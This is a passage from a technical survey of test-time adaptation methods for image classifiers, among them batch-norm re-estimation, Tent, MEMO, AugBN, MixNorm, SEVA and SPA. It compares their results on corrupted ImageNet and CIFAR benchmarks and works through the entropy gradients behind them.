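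They then tested 25 pretrained networks from torchvision, a widely used software library, with $n=2000$ and $N=0$. The networks ranged from small ones for mobile phones to large residual networks. All 25 improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

The number of images and the prior strength have to suit each other, as these mCE values for the ResNet-50 show:

| Test images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
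|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 256 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.7 |

With a single image and $N=1$, the network does worse than AlexNet. With $N=16$, the same image lowers the mCE by about five points, although its weight is only 1/17. Beyond 32 images, adding more helps little, and the choice of $N$ matters much less. The lowest mCE in the full grid was about 61.3, for $n=N=256$. This is slightly better than using all 50,000 images without the training statistics, so those statistics were still of some use. The best $N$ also grew with $n$, which the formula for a single channel mean doesn't predict.

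Two other groups found similar gains in the same year. Benz and colleagues measured the statistics once on 32 random images for each corruption and severity, then used them for the whole test set. This reduced the ResNet-50's mCE to 64.9 and lowered the mCE of six torchvision networks by 7 to 12 points. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an mCE of 60.28 with their own ResNet-50. When they kept the statistics from the first batch for all later batches with the same corruption, the results were only marginally worse. A user with one representative batch can therefore freeze the new statistics, so that predictions no longer depend on which images arrive together.

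Re-estimating the statistics also improves models already trained for robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix improved from 65.3 to 51.0, and one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, another augmentation method, improved from 53.6 to 45.4.

A network without batch normalisation has no stored statistics to replace. Group normalisation, for example, computes means and variances from each image separately, in training and at test time. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and measured an mCE of 72.4. That is better than the batch-normalised ResNet-50 before adaptation (76.7) but much worse than that network after adaptation (62.2).

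### Shifts that new statistics do not repair

New statistics help when a corruption affects a channel in roughly the same way in every image and at every position. They can do harm when the measured mean changes for another reason. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) constructed three such cases, all with $N=0$, in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*.

Re-estimating the statistics can lower accuracy when class frequencies change, even if the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a feature has mean $-2$ for one class and $+2$ for the other, both with variance 1, and the classifier decides by its sign. With equally common classes, the overall mean is 0 and the error rate is about 2.3%. If seven eighths of the test images belong to the negative class, the mean becomes $-1.5$. Re-estimation moves it back to 0, which shifts the negative class from $-2$ to $-0.5$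 and puts about 31% of that class on the wrong side. When Burns and Steinhardt adapted a network to corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, its accuracy fell below 50%.

Adapting only the first 21 of the network's 37 batch-normalisation layers kept accuracy high even on batches with an unusual mix of classes. The early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which different classes share, while the late ones respond to features of particular classes. Adapting only the late layers doesn't work. When Nado and colleagues used new statistics in the final normalisation layer alone, the network did worse than with no adaptation. Adapting only the early layers is a sensible precaution when a batch may have an unusual mix of classes.

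The change can also differ between parts of the image. Burns and Steinhardt covered the edges of each picture with a black border, leaving the central quarter of its area visible. The border lowers the mean in some channels and raises it in others, and the new statistics then rescale the centre even though it hasn't changed. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. Letterboxed video or a camera with a partly covered lens might cause the same problem.

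In the third case, the shift varies between images. Suppose the activations for one class form two equal clusters, around $-9$ and $-1$, and the classifier again decides by the sign. If three quarters of the test images come from the cluster at $-9$, restoring the old mean and variance moves the other cluster from $-1$ to about $+1.9$, on the wrong side of the boundary. Batches that mix several corruptions cause a related problem.

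Adaptation can lower accuracy when there is little to correct. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's test images. Schneider and colleagues found no gain on it, and the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy, still improved from 0.085 to 0.065. Burns and Steinhardt attribute most such losses to augmentation, since the stored statistics come from randomly cropped and flipped training images and the new ones from plain test images. They prevented the loss by measuring the new statistics on test images with the training augmentations applied, then predicting on the plain images.

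Results on the other ImageNet test sets vary with how much their images have in common. With adaptation, a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, but only with batches of more than 32 images. On ImageNet-A, its error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the problem there is the features, which new means and variances do not change.

Gains also disappeared for networks trained on very large collections. For a ResNeXt, a variant of the residual network, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimation only changed the mCE from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it worsened the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation hurt a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images that resemble the corrupted ones, which would make the stored statistics better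 than those measured on a small batch. If so, the ten-point gains on torchvision networks are a poor guide to models with large-scale pretraining, even those with batch normalisation.

### Statistics from augmented copies

When only one image is available, augmented copies can enlarge the sample. Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *SITA*, do this with a method called AugBN. It works as follows:

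1. Make two copies of the image, each with a random combination of colour changes, rotation, reflection and flips.
2. Run the image and its copies through the network together. At each batch-normalisation layer, compute a weighted mean and variance in which the original counts for half and the copies share the other half.
3. Mix these with the stored statistics, giving the stored ones a weight $\lambda$.
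4. Predict on the original image, then reset the model.

The weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $N/(N+n)$, so $N=16$ with one image gives a weight of about 0.94. Plain AugBN uses a fixed $\lambda$, which Khurana and colleagues chose on the held-out corruptions: 0.9 for ImageNet-C and 0.7 for CIFAR-10-C. An extended version sets the weight for each image by trying eight values of $\lambda$, keeping the three predictions with the lowest entropy and taking a majority vote. The eight trials fit into one batch but involve processing 24 versions of the image, so this method saves little computation compared with averaging over 24 copies.

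Khurana and colleagues tested all methods on one image at a time, with a 26-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for the ImageNet sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, at severity 5 for the two corruption benchmarks:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 61.4 | 20.5 | 35.4 |
| Prediction averaging, same augmentations | 61.3 | 20.5 | 35.2 |
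| Statistics of the one image only | 55.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Single-image batch-norm adaptation, $N=16$ | 65.1 | 24.5 | 38.4 |
| AugBN, fixed weight | 71.8 | 25.0 | 39.5 |
| AugBN, weight set per image | 73.1 | 25.5 | 40.3 |

Augmented copies helped when used to estimate the statistics, but averaging predictions over the same kinds of copies did not. This is a weak test of averaging, though, because the augmentations include vertical flips and strong colour changes, which few averaging policies would use.

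On ImageNet-C, the copies improved on ordinary single-image adaptation by only half a point. The gain looks much larger on CIFAR-10-C, but AugBN gave the test image a weight of 0.3 there, compared with 1/17 in the method it outperformed, so some of the gain may come from the weight rather than the copies. The larger weight can also reduce accuracy. Under the strongest JPEG compression, AugBN lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.4%, although it raised accuracy from 18.5% to 57.3% under the strongest contrast change.

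*MIXNORM* (Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2021) replaces each batch-normalisation layer with one that mixes running and local statistics. The running statistics start at the stored values and move a small fraction $\tau$ towards those of each new image. With $\tau=0.001$, the stored values lose half their weight after about 700 images. The local statistics come from the current image and one cropped or flipped copy, and have a weight of between 1% and 20% in the mixture. Because the running statistics depend on earlier images, MixNorm is an online method even when the images arrive one by one.

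Hu and colleagues measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-10-C, with all 15 corruptions shuffled together at severity 5:

| Statistics used | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Stored only | 50.5 |
| Image and copy only | 68.7 |
| Running only | 38.5 |
| Running and local, mixed | 32.0 |

Running statistics account for 12 of the 18.5 points gained, so most of the improvement came from earlier images. With one corruption at a time, MixNorm's error was about 22%. On ImageNet-C, its error was 74.4% with one corruption at a time and 78.9% with all corruptions mixed. Hu and colleagues give no error for the source model there, so the size of the gain is unknown.

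Khurana and colleagues compare AugBN's 71.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with MixNorm's 68.0%. This comparison doesn't establish which method is better, because the MixNorm figure is for the shuffled corruptions and the two methods started from different networks, with accuracies of 61.4% and 49.5%.

Both papers discuss tuning. Khurana and colleagues object that earlier methods, including that of Schneider and colleagues, rely on settings chosen in advance, even though nobody can expect to have labelled examples of an unknown corruption to tune them on. A fixed $\lambda$ that suits corrupted images is also wrong for clean ones, which are best classified with the stored statistics. When they used entropy to choose the weight, their method kept the stored statistics for most clean images and gave more weight to the test image under strong contrast changes.

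The objection also applies to plain AugBN. Khurana and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 for the three milder severities of CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 for the two strongest, which requires knowing the severity. Hu and colleagues tuned MixNorm on Gaussian noise at severity 5, which is one of the test corruptions, and used different settings for single and mixed corruptions. For the mixed ImageNet-C images they reduced $\tau$ to one millionth. At that rate the running statistics are still about 95% stored values after 50,000 images, so the memory of earlier test images, which produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C, contributed almost nothing. They acknowledge that finding good settings is still a challenge for test-time adaptation. The version of AugBN that sets its weight per image comes closest to avoiding the problem because it used the same eight candidates and the same vote on every dataset, but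 the augmentations still have to be chosen by hand.

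## Updating the weights by minimising entropy

Tent and MEMO go further than batch-norm adaptation: they change trained weights by gradient descent, with entropy taking the place of the training error.

### Tent

For a batch of $n$ test images, Tent's loss is the mean entropy of the predictions:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_m)\big).$$

The default online procedure is:

1. Discard the stored means and variances, and freeze every weight except the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.
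2. Run a batch through the network, normalising each layer with statistics measured on that batch.
3. Output the predictions and compute their mean entropy.
4. Take one gradient step on the scales and shifts, then move on to the next batch.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.00025. On the CIFAR datasets, they used batches of 128 and Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of a network's weights.

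Tent relies on having many predictions to work with. To lower the entropy of a single prediction $p$ as fast as possible, one moves the logit of class $k$ in proportion to

$$p_k\,[\log p_k + H(p)].$$

A step on the logits of one image never lowers the logit of the most probable class, so it only confirms the model's existing answer. In a batch, all images share scales and shifts, and some contribute more to the step than others. With two classes, the formula gives a push of 0.20 for an image whose top class has probability 0.90, but only 0.05 when that probability is 0.55. Fairly confident predictions therefore have the most influence on the shared weights, and the resulting change can switch the predicted class of images that were nearly tied.

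Minimising entropy helps if the confident predictions are mostly right. At severity 5, batch-norm adaptation alone gave an error of 42.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 17.3% on CIFAR-10-C, and Tent lowered these to 37.3% and 14.3%. But when Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Even on CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in log loss was only 0.22.

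Results also depend on which weights are updated. In the same paper, updating all the weights never improved on the source model, and updating only the last layer improved results at first but then made them worse. But on VisDA-C, where a network trained on rendered 3D models has to recognise real objects, updating everything except the final classifier reduced Tent's error from 45.6% to 39.6%.

Entropy minimisation can work with a single image if the model makes many predictions for it. In semantic segmentation, the model classifies every pixel, and Tent raised a street-scene model's overlap score from 28.8% to 36.4% by adapting to one image at a time, with ten steps per image. An image classifier makes only one prediction per image, so MEMO creates augmented copies of the image to get more.

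### MEMO

MEMO handles each test image separately:

1. Draw $B$ random transformations and apply them to the image $x$, giving copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_B$. Zhang and colleagues make the copies with AugMix.
2. Run the copies through the source model and average their class probabilities to get $\bar{p}$.
3. Compute the marginal entropy $H(\bar{p})$.
4. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower it.
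5. Classify the original, unaugmented image with the updated model.
6. Restore the source model before the next image.

If the network has batch-normalisation layers, Zhang and colleagues by default also apply single-image batch-norm adaptation with $N=16$ whenever they run the model. Their other settings depend on the network:

| Source model | Copies $B$ | Optimiser | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
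| ResNet-26 (CIFAR-10) | 32 | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 64 | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.00025 |
| RVT\*-small (ImageNet) | 64 | AdamW, weight decay 0.01 | 0.00001 |

RVT\*-small is a vision transformer designed for robustness. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a set of patches. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. MEMO needs no labels to run, but Zhang and colleagues chose these settings using labelled images from the benchmarks' held-out validation corruptions.

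Four or eight copies already gave a good part of the improvement on ImageNet-R. Restoring the weights in step 6 seems to be essential. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes build up over many images, MEMO tended to collapse, for example by giving every input the same label with full confidence.

They also tried adapting only when the marginal entropy was above half its maximum, which did slightly worse on the validation corruptions. They left open when to skip the update. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) addresses this with a rule for selecting which images to adapt on. Combined with MEMO on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R, the rule selected images better than random choice and two existing scores.

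### The push on each copy

Gradient descent on the marginal entropy changes the logits of every copy, and the direction can be worked out exactly. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ on copy $i$, and $p_{ik}$ the corresponding probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_{iy}}{\partial z_{ik}} = p_{iy}\,(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p_{ik}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if $y=k$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $\bar{p}_y$ is $-(\log \bar{p}_y + 1)$, and each copy contributes a share $1/B$ to the average. By the chain rule,

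$$\frac{\partial H(\bar{p})}{\partial z_{ik}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_y (\log \bar{p}_y + 1)\,p_{iy}\,(\mathbf{1}[y=k]-p_{ik}) = -\frac{1}{B}\,p_{ik}\,[\log \bar{p}_k + C_i],$$

with

$$C_i = -\sum_y p_{iy}\log\bar{p}_y.$$

The constant 1 drops out because the copy's probabilities add up to 1. Descent goes against the gradient, so the push on class $k$ is proportional to $p_{ik}\,[\log\bar{p}_k + C_i]$. The term $C_i$ is the cross-entropy between copy $i$ and the average, and it is large when classes with high probability in the copy have low probability in the average. The push is upward if $-\log\bar{p}_k$ is smaller than $C_i$, and downward if it is larger.

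Take the four copies from the earlier example, whose average is (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). Copy 1 has probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), so

$$C_1 = 0.50 \times 1.050 + 0.40 \times 0.598 + 0.10 \times 2.303 = 0.994.$$

The push on class 2 is $0.40 \times (-0.598 + 0.994) = +0.159$, and the push on class 1 is $0.50 \times (-1.050 + 0.994) = -0.028$. Lowering copy 1's own entropy would do something quite different: it would push class 1 up by 0.125 and class 2 by only 0.011. The table gives both sets of pushes for all four copies, leaving out the common factor $1/B$:

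| Copy | Prediction | Marginal entropy: class 1, class 2 | Own entropy: class 1, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | −0.028, +0.159 | +0.125, +0.011 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | −0.035, +0.168 | +0.068, +0.068 |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | −0.038, +0.183 | −0.162, +0.312 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.65, 0.10) | −0.042, +0.184 | −0.132, +0.277 |

Minimising marginal entropy raises the probability of class 2 and lowers that of class 1 on every copy, including the one that prefers class 1. MEMO therefore moves each copy's prediction towards the class that the average favours, but not towards the average probabilities themselves. For example, copy 3 already gives class 2 a higher probability than the average does, and MEMO raises it further.

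### Why the result can differ from averaging

MEMO differs from prediction averaging, even though it pulls everything towards the average's answer, because it can't set each copy's logits directly. Instead, it changes weights that all the copies and the original image share.

The biases of the final layer are the simplest case, since a bias adds the same amount to a class's logit on every input. The pushes from the four copies average to (−0.036, +0.173, −0.138). Prediction averaging switches the answer to class 2 directly. MEMO classifies the original image, which has probability 0.50 for class 1 and 0.42 for class 2. Its answer switches only if the step raises the logit of class 2 by more than $\log(0.50/0.42) = 0.174$ relative to class 1. With the biases alone, that would take a learning rate of about 0.83. MEMO uses rates thousands of times smaller for the ImageNet networks, but it changes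 millions of weights at once, and their effects add up.

How much the update changes the prediction for the original image, and in which direction, depends on how similarly the network processes the original and its copies. A prediction with a large margin on the original can survive the update, so MEMO may keep an answer that averaging would overturn. The update can also help where the averaged prediction is poor. On ImageNet-C, averaging over AugMix copies made RVT\*-small perform worse, while MEMO improved it a great deal. MEMO can't have achieved that improvement simply by adopting the averaged predictions.

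### Agreement and confidence

Zhang and colleagues write that marginal entropy cannot easily be split into a part for the copies' agreement and a part for the model's confidence, but there is an exact identity that does so:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} D(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

The divergence $D$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The identity splits marginal entropy into the copies' mean entropy and a measure of their disagreement. In the example, 0.927 = 0.888 + 0.039, so disagreement accounts for only about 4% of the total.

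To test how much each part matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced marginal entropy with two other objectives. The first, which they call conditional entropy, is the mean entropy of the copies and leaves out the disagreement term. The second, pairwise cross-entropy, averages $-\sum_y p_{iy}\log p_{jy}$ over all pairs of different copies, and they describe it as encouraging agreement without confidence. But each term equals $H(p_i) + D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$, so minimising it also pushes down the entropy of each copy, and neither objective tests agreement on its own.

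They also ran MEMO with the crops and flips commonly used in training instead of AugMix. These are the error rates of a ResNet-26 in percent, where CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to match CIFAR-10:

| Objective and copies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| MEMO (marginal entropy, AugMix) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Pairwise cross-entropy, AugMix | 7.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
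| Conditional entropy, AugMix | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Marginal entropy, crops and flips | 7.2 | 14.6 | 20.2 |

All the variants recover most of the gain. On corrupted images, MEMO beats the alternative objectives by 0.4 points, and using AugMix instead of crops and flips improves the result by 0.6 points. On the uncorrupted sets, crops and flips do as well as AugMix. The network was trained with crops and flips, which probably favours them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that AugMix may have a larger advantage on networks trained with heavy augmentation.

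The worked example helps to explain why conditional entropy comes so close to MEMO. Conditional entropy pushes copy 1 towards class 1, while MEMO pushes it towards class 2. But averaged over the copies, conditional entropy's push on the shared biases is (−0.025, +0.167, −0.141), almost the same as MEMO's. The two copies that are confident in class 2 have enough influence on this average to move the other two towards that class as well.

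### Where MEMO's gain comes from

Is it the copies that matter, or would it be enough to lower the entropy of the image itself? Zhang and colleagues tested this by running Tent on one unaugmented image at a time, with a reset after each image and single-image batch-norm statistics. The mCE values on ImageNet-C were:

| Procedure | ResNet-50 | RVT\*-small |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 76.7 | 49.4 |
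| Single-image batch-norm adaptation | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| Tent on one unaugmented image | 70.4 | 47.9 |
| Conditional entropy over the copies | not reported | 41.2 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 40.6 |

On RVT\*-small, Tent on one image gains almost nothing over the new statistics alone, as one would expect from a loss that mostly reinforces the model's existing prediction. Lowering the mean entropy of augmented copies (the conditional entropy) brings the mCE down to 41.2, and adding the disagreement term to get MEMO lowers it by only another 0.6. The gain on this model therefore comes mainly from adapting on varied copies. ImageNet-R shows the same pattern, with errors of 50.9% for Tent on one image, 44.2% for conditional entropy and 43.8% for MEMO.

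Conditional entropy and MEMO differ only in their objective, so comparing them isolates its effect. The step from 47.9 to 41.2 is harder to interpret because Tent updates only scales and shifts, while the other two procedures update every weight. The optimiser probably differs as well, since Zhang and colleagues generally got better results for Tent on this transformer with plain gradient descent than with the AdamW they used for MEMO. Some of the 6.7 points may come from these differences. Running AdamW on all the weights with a single unaugmented image would show how many, but they don't report such a run.

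On the ordinary ResNet-50, however, 5.3 points of MEMO's 6.8-point improvement come from the single-image statistics, and MEMO is only half a point better than Tent on one image. Later measurements at severity 5 are consistent with this. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that MEMO raised accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9% on a batch-normalised ResNet-50. *SEVA* (Hu, Hu and Duan, 2025) reports a rise from only 30.6% to 31.2% on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which has no stored statistics to correct. In the same paper, a vision transformer that also lacks batch normalisation improved from 29.9% to 39.1%. MEMO's weight update therefore seems to improve accuracy far more in these transformers than in ordinary residual networks, but none of these experiments explains why.

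### Agreement with the original image

Teja S and Fleuret (2021) arrived at a similar loss in *Test time Adaptation through Perturbation Robustness* while Zhang and colleagues were developing MEMO. They make two augmented copies of each test image and average the predictions for the original and both copies. Their loss is the mean divergence of the three predictions from that average, plus the entropy of the prediction for the original. By the identity above, the marginal entropy of the same three predictions is the same divergence plus the mean entropy of all three, so the two losses differ only in the entropy term.

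They apply the loss differently, however. They adapt on batches of 200 images for the CIFAR sets and 64 for VisDA-C, and they update all the weights for five iterations at a learning rate of 0.0001. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| Tent | 81.4 | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Their loss, RandAugment copies | 80.9 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
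| Their loss, AugMix copies | 81.2 | 65.7 | 67.2 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations at a set strength. The choice between the two augmentations made little difference, but mild settings of both worked best. On the corruption benchmarks, augmented copies add at most about a point to Tent's accuracy. The six-point lead on VisDA-C is larger, but it may come partly from updating more weights, since Tent itself gained a lot there from updating more layers. Both methods also depended on the batch size, so these results don't carry over to single images.

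### Training repeatedly on the same images

Tent takes one gradient step on each batch and then discards it. Hu, Hu and Duan tested whether more steps on the same images would help. They used SAR, an online method that also minimises entropy but skips images whose predictions are too uncertain. On ImageNet-C's snow images, repeated steps on the unaugmented images that SAR selected were unstable, and collapse came sooner with more repetitions. Extra steps with augmentation gave a steady improvement.

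Hu, Hu and Duan compared four kinds of augmentation. AugMix and vicinal augmentation, which adds random noise to the network's internal features instead of the image, worked best. CutMix and Manifold Mix, which combine different images or their features, helped less. They attributed the smaller gains to the lack of labels, which these methods normally mix along with the images.

Their own method, SEVA, gets much of this benefit without making any copies. Suppose the last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $a_k \cdot z + b_k$ from a feature vector $z$, and noise with covariance $\Sigma$ is added to $z$. Because the noise is Gaussian, the average of $e^{a_k \cdot z + b_k}$ over infinitely many noisy copies has a simple formula. Hu, Hu and Duan use it to derive a loss called Augmented Entropy:

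$$L_{AE} = \sum_j \hat{p}_j \log \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{\frac{1}{2}(a_j-a_i)\Sigma(a_j-a_i)^{\top}}.$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary prediction and $\hat{p}$ is the prediction after averaging the exponentials over the noise. With no noise, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy. The formula is an approximation, because the derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, although the paper presents it as an upper bound on the mean entropy of the noisy copies.

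The exponential term is larger for classes with very different weight vectors. Suppose the model's prediction and $\hat{p}$ are both split evenly between two classes. If the classes have nearly the same weights, the loss is close to the ordinary entropy of 0.69. If $(a_j-a_i)\Sigma(a_j-a_i)^{\top}$ is 4, the loss is $\log(1+e^2)$, or about 2.13. SEVA skips images whose loss is above $\log 1000$, so it tends to leave out images for which the prediction is split between unrelated classes. It takes a single step on the rest, updating only the scales and shifts, as Tent does.

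Hu, Hu and Duan measured the effects of the loss and the selection rule separately. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5, on a stream with extreme class imbalance:

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary entropy | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary entropy with selection | 39.5 | 54.9 |
| Augmented Entropy | 28.2 | 61.0 |
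| Augmented Entropy with selection | 42.1 | 63.4 |

Replacing the loss helped the transformer more than selecting images did. For the ResNet, selecting images mattered much more, and without selection even Augmented Entropy left the model worse than before. Simulated augmentation can make each step more useful, but it isn't enough to keep an online method stable on every network. Accuracy also fell when Hu, Hu and Duan doubled their default noise scale.

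### The original image as a target

MEMO treats all copies alike and lets their average decide. CoTTA, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes among the consistency-based methods, also uses an average over augmented views, but as a training target for the model. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation*, use the prediction on the original image as the target instead. Their method, SPA, works as follows:

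1. Make a deteriorated copy of the test image.
2. Predict on both, and treat the original's prediction as fixed.
3. Take a gradient step that brings the copy's prediction closer to the original's, but only if the model is more confident on the original.

The reasoning is that the model usually does better on the original than on a copy with less information in it, so the original should teach the copy and not the other way round. SPA carries its changes forward from batch to batch and updates the normalisation layers, plus a small added layer that initially has no effect. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 70.1%, compared with 59.6% for Tent. (This is a much stronger source model than the transformer in the SEVA experiments, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.)

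Accuracy fell to 4.9% when Niu and colleagues removed the one-way target and let the gradient flow through the original's prediction as well. A model can minimise a pure agreement loss by giving every image the same prediction, and fixing the target makes that solution harder to reach. Dropping the confidence check lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Niu and colleagues also kept the procedure the same and varied the way of making the copy:

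| Deterioration | Mean accuracy, ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|
| None (source model) | 55.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.4 |
| Brightness change | 50.5 |
| Contrast change | 59.3 |
| Greyscale | 62.3 |
| AugMix | 63.5 |
| Random masking of image regions | 64.9 |
| Added noise | 65.6 |
| Masking low frequencies | 67.8 |
| Crops and colour changes from SimCLR | 68.1 |
| Masking low frequencies and adding noise (SPA) | 70.1 |

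Low frequencies are an image's broad variations in light and colour, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Niu and colleagues argue that a copy has to differ enough from the original for the model to learn from it. Most of an image's signal is in the low frequencies, so masking some of them changes the image substantially. Masking only high frequencies changed little and gave an accuracy of 16.8%. SimCLR, a method for training networks without labels, uses much stronger augmentations and came within two points of SPA.

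An augmentation that works well on average can still fail severely under one particular corruption. Greyscale copies helped on most corruptions but reduced accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 0.4%. Added noise on its own lowered accuracy on the same images to 21.6%.

The noise added to the copies also overlaps with the benchmark, which includes three kinds of noise. This overlap doesn't seem to explain much of SPA's result, since adding noise on top of low-frequency masking raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Gaussian noise but by 3.5 points each on snow and zoom blur.

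## Averaging and adaptation compared on the same models

Finding out whether averaging or adaptation works better requires running both on the same trained networks. Zhang and colleagues made the original comparison in their 2021 paper introducing MEMO, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. They used the same AugMix copies for averaging as for MEMO, so the two methods make copies the same way but use them differently.

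### Scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

The table gives results for the ordinary ResNet-50 and for RVT\*-small, the robust vision transformer. ImageNet-C scores are mCE, and the others are error rates in percent. Lower is better for both.

| Method | ResNet-50: C | R | A | RVT\*-small: C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
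| Prediction averaging | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-image batch-norm adaptation | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation, 256 images | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Tent, episodic | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | not run | not run | not run |
| Tent, online | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |
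| Tent on all weights | not run | not run | not run | 44.7 | 74.1 | 81.1 |

Averaging is the only method here that raised the error on ImageNet-C. It also did so on the two other networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on all three benchmarks, both ResNet-50s with special training. The mCE rose from 53.6 to 55.2 on the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and from 74.8 to 75.7 on the one trained with CutMix and moment exchange (a method that mixes the features of different images). But averaging lowered the error of all four networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

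Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility, which their paper doesn't test, is that a corrupted photograph has already lost so much detail that altering it further makes it unrecognisable, while a cartoon or a tattoo keeps its strong outlines. The model would then assign the true class less probability on altered copies of the photograph than on the original, so averaging its predictions over the copies wouldn't help.

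The ranking of the adaptation methods depends on the network. On the ordinary ResNet-50, online Tent, which has already adapted to every earlier image in the stream, beats MEMO by 15.5 points of mCE. On the transformer, MEMO beats every batch method on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although it uses only one image at a time.

Because Tent helped the transformer so little, Zhang and colleagues also tried letting it update all the weights. This improved the mCE on ImageNet-C from 46.8 to 44.7, but it raised the error on ImageNet-R to 74.1%, nearly 22 points above the source model. Choosing this version of Tent by its ImageNet-C score would therefore have made the model much worse on renditions.

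### The statistics and the weight update

The MEMO scores include single-image batch-norm adaptation, and the averaging scores don't. MEMO's eight-point lead over averaging on ImageNet-C with the ResNet-50 therefore combines two changes, and only one of them has anything to do with the gradient step. Splitting MEMO's gain at the statistics step gives the following changes in mCE or error, where a negative number is an improvement:

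| Source model | Benchmark | Averaging alone | Single-image statistics alone | Adding MEMO's update to the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | +1.2 | −5.3 | −1.5 |
| | ImageNet-R | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet-C | +1.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| | ImageNet-R | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | ImageNet-C | +0.9 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
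| | ImageNet-R | −1.8 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| RVT\*-small | ImageNet-C | +3.6 | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| | ImageNet-R | −3.3 | −1.2 | −7.3 |

(These differences come from the scores, because at least one printed difference is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give MEMO's gain on ImageNet-R for the network trained with moment exchange and CutMix as 3.3 points, but the error falls from 64.5% to 59.4%, which is 5.1.)

On all three ResNet-50s, the statistics account for more of the gain on ImageNet-C than the weight update does. On the transformer, the update accounts for 7.4 of the 8.8 points gained.

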